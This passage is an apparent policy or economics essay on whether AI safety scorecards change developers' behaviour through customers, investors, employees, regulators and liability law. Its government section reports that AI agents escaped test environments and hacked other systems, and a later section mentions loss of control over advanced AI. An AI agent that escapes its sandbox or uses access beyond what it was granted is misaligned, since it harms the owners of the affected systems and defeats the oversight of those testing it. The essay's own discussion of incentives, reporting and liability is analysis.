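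Buyers can also penalize conduct that a scorecard rewards. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. The reviewers gave Anthropic credit for its limits on surveillance, which improved its grade.

The models predict that reports have more effect when products are close substitutes. Businesses can switch between leading AI models more easily than between many other products, but the closest substitutes also have similar grades. In the 100-buyer example with *k* = 40, suppose buyers treat a company's score, divided by the maximum of 4.3, as the chance that it is clean. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI would then move only 3 or 4 of a firm's 50 customers, while the gap between Anthropic and xAI would move about 19. A firm that cheated and fell from Anthropic's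 score to OpenAI's would earn 279 instead of 200, so cheating would be profitable. If it fell to xAI's score, it would earn 188, so cheating would not be profitable. These numbers are invented, but they show why a small difference in grades between rivals probably gives neither much reason to change.

Investors have a narrower interest, unless they also care about the harm itself. Stelling and colleagues suggest that they could use framework scores to judge their exposure to AI risks. Some of these risks are already expensive. A jury awarded $375 million against Meta over harm to children. But investors can read about a verdict without a scorecard, so a scorecard would add something only if its grades predicted the next one. Middling grades have not stopped the leading companies from growing. Wan and colleagues describe OpenAI as the world's most valuable private company in 2025, and Anthropic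 as one of the fastest-growing technology companies in history. This doesn't show whether the companies would have grown faster with better grades. The November statement may be a better test, because it came shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market flotation, when many investors had to decide what the company was worth.

### Employees and governments

Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public ratings particularly when their reputation affects whom they can hire. This could matter a great deal in AI, where a small number of researchers are hard to replace. But employees usually know more than the raters do. Staff at Google DeepMind, for example, objected to military contracts, which they could judge without a grade. A scorecard is probably more useful to someone choosing between job offers than to a current employee. None of the three scorecards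 tracks hiring.

Governments have made some use of scorecards. Wan and colleagues report that the 2023 Transparency Index contributed to the European Union's transparency rules for general-purpose AI models and to a bill in the US Congress. They created the index, so they are not neutral judges of its influence, and many other groups were pressing for similar rules. Still, lawmakers can use a list of 100 specific disclosures more easily than customers can, because lawmakers can make the disclosures compulsory.

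The law has also changed what SaferAI's scores measure. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, although it is not yet clear what counts as a violation. Breaking a promise in a framework used to have almost no consequences, and now it can lead to a fine. However, the fine is small for companies of this size, and it gives them a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies already qualify their commitments to important steps, including pausing development, with phrases such as "as appropriate".

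Governments have taken their strongest actions in response to specific events, not poor grades. In June 2026, within days of the release of a new Anthropic model, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the European Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Investigators can obtain records that scorecard publishers cannot. But if regulators punish only the companies that report their own incidents, others will learn not to report theirs, unless the penalty for failing to report is larger.

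### People who never bought anything

In all the activist models, a report works because some buyers dislike the harm. The companies whose systems the test models entered need not have been the developers' customers, and neither would the victims of an attack that an AI model helped to plan need to be. Customers who would pay to avoid a risk to themselves may pay much less to spare strangers. In Bartling and colleagues' laboratory market, many traders would not pay to spare a bystander.

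AI products can also harm the people who use them, as the lawsuits over suicides allege. Users and parents have a personal reason to check grades for this kind of harm, so a scorecard on it might well affect sales. The AI Safety Index combines harm to users and harm to strangers in one overall score.

The Future of Life Institute worries most about a loss of control over advanced AI, which would harm buyers and everyone else alike. One customer's choice barely changes that risk, so the customer has little reason to pay for a safer developer. Companies do worst in the Existential Safety domain, where none scored above a D+ and six of the nine failed. The models would predict such grades for conduct that customers hardly reward, but the grades could also mean that nobody yet knows how to solve the problem.

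Strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm it causes even if it was not careless, would let harmed strangers claim compensation even if no customer cared. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, notes that it might not work and could curtail open-source AI. Strict liability might also push AI companies into competing with their own customers. It suits the break-ins better than child labour in a distant shirt factory, because a company can often detect a break-in and trace who did it. It would help least with the largest disasters, which could cost far more than any developer could pay.
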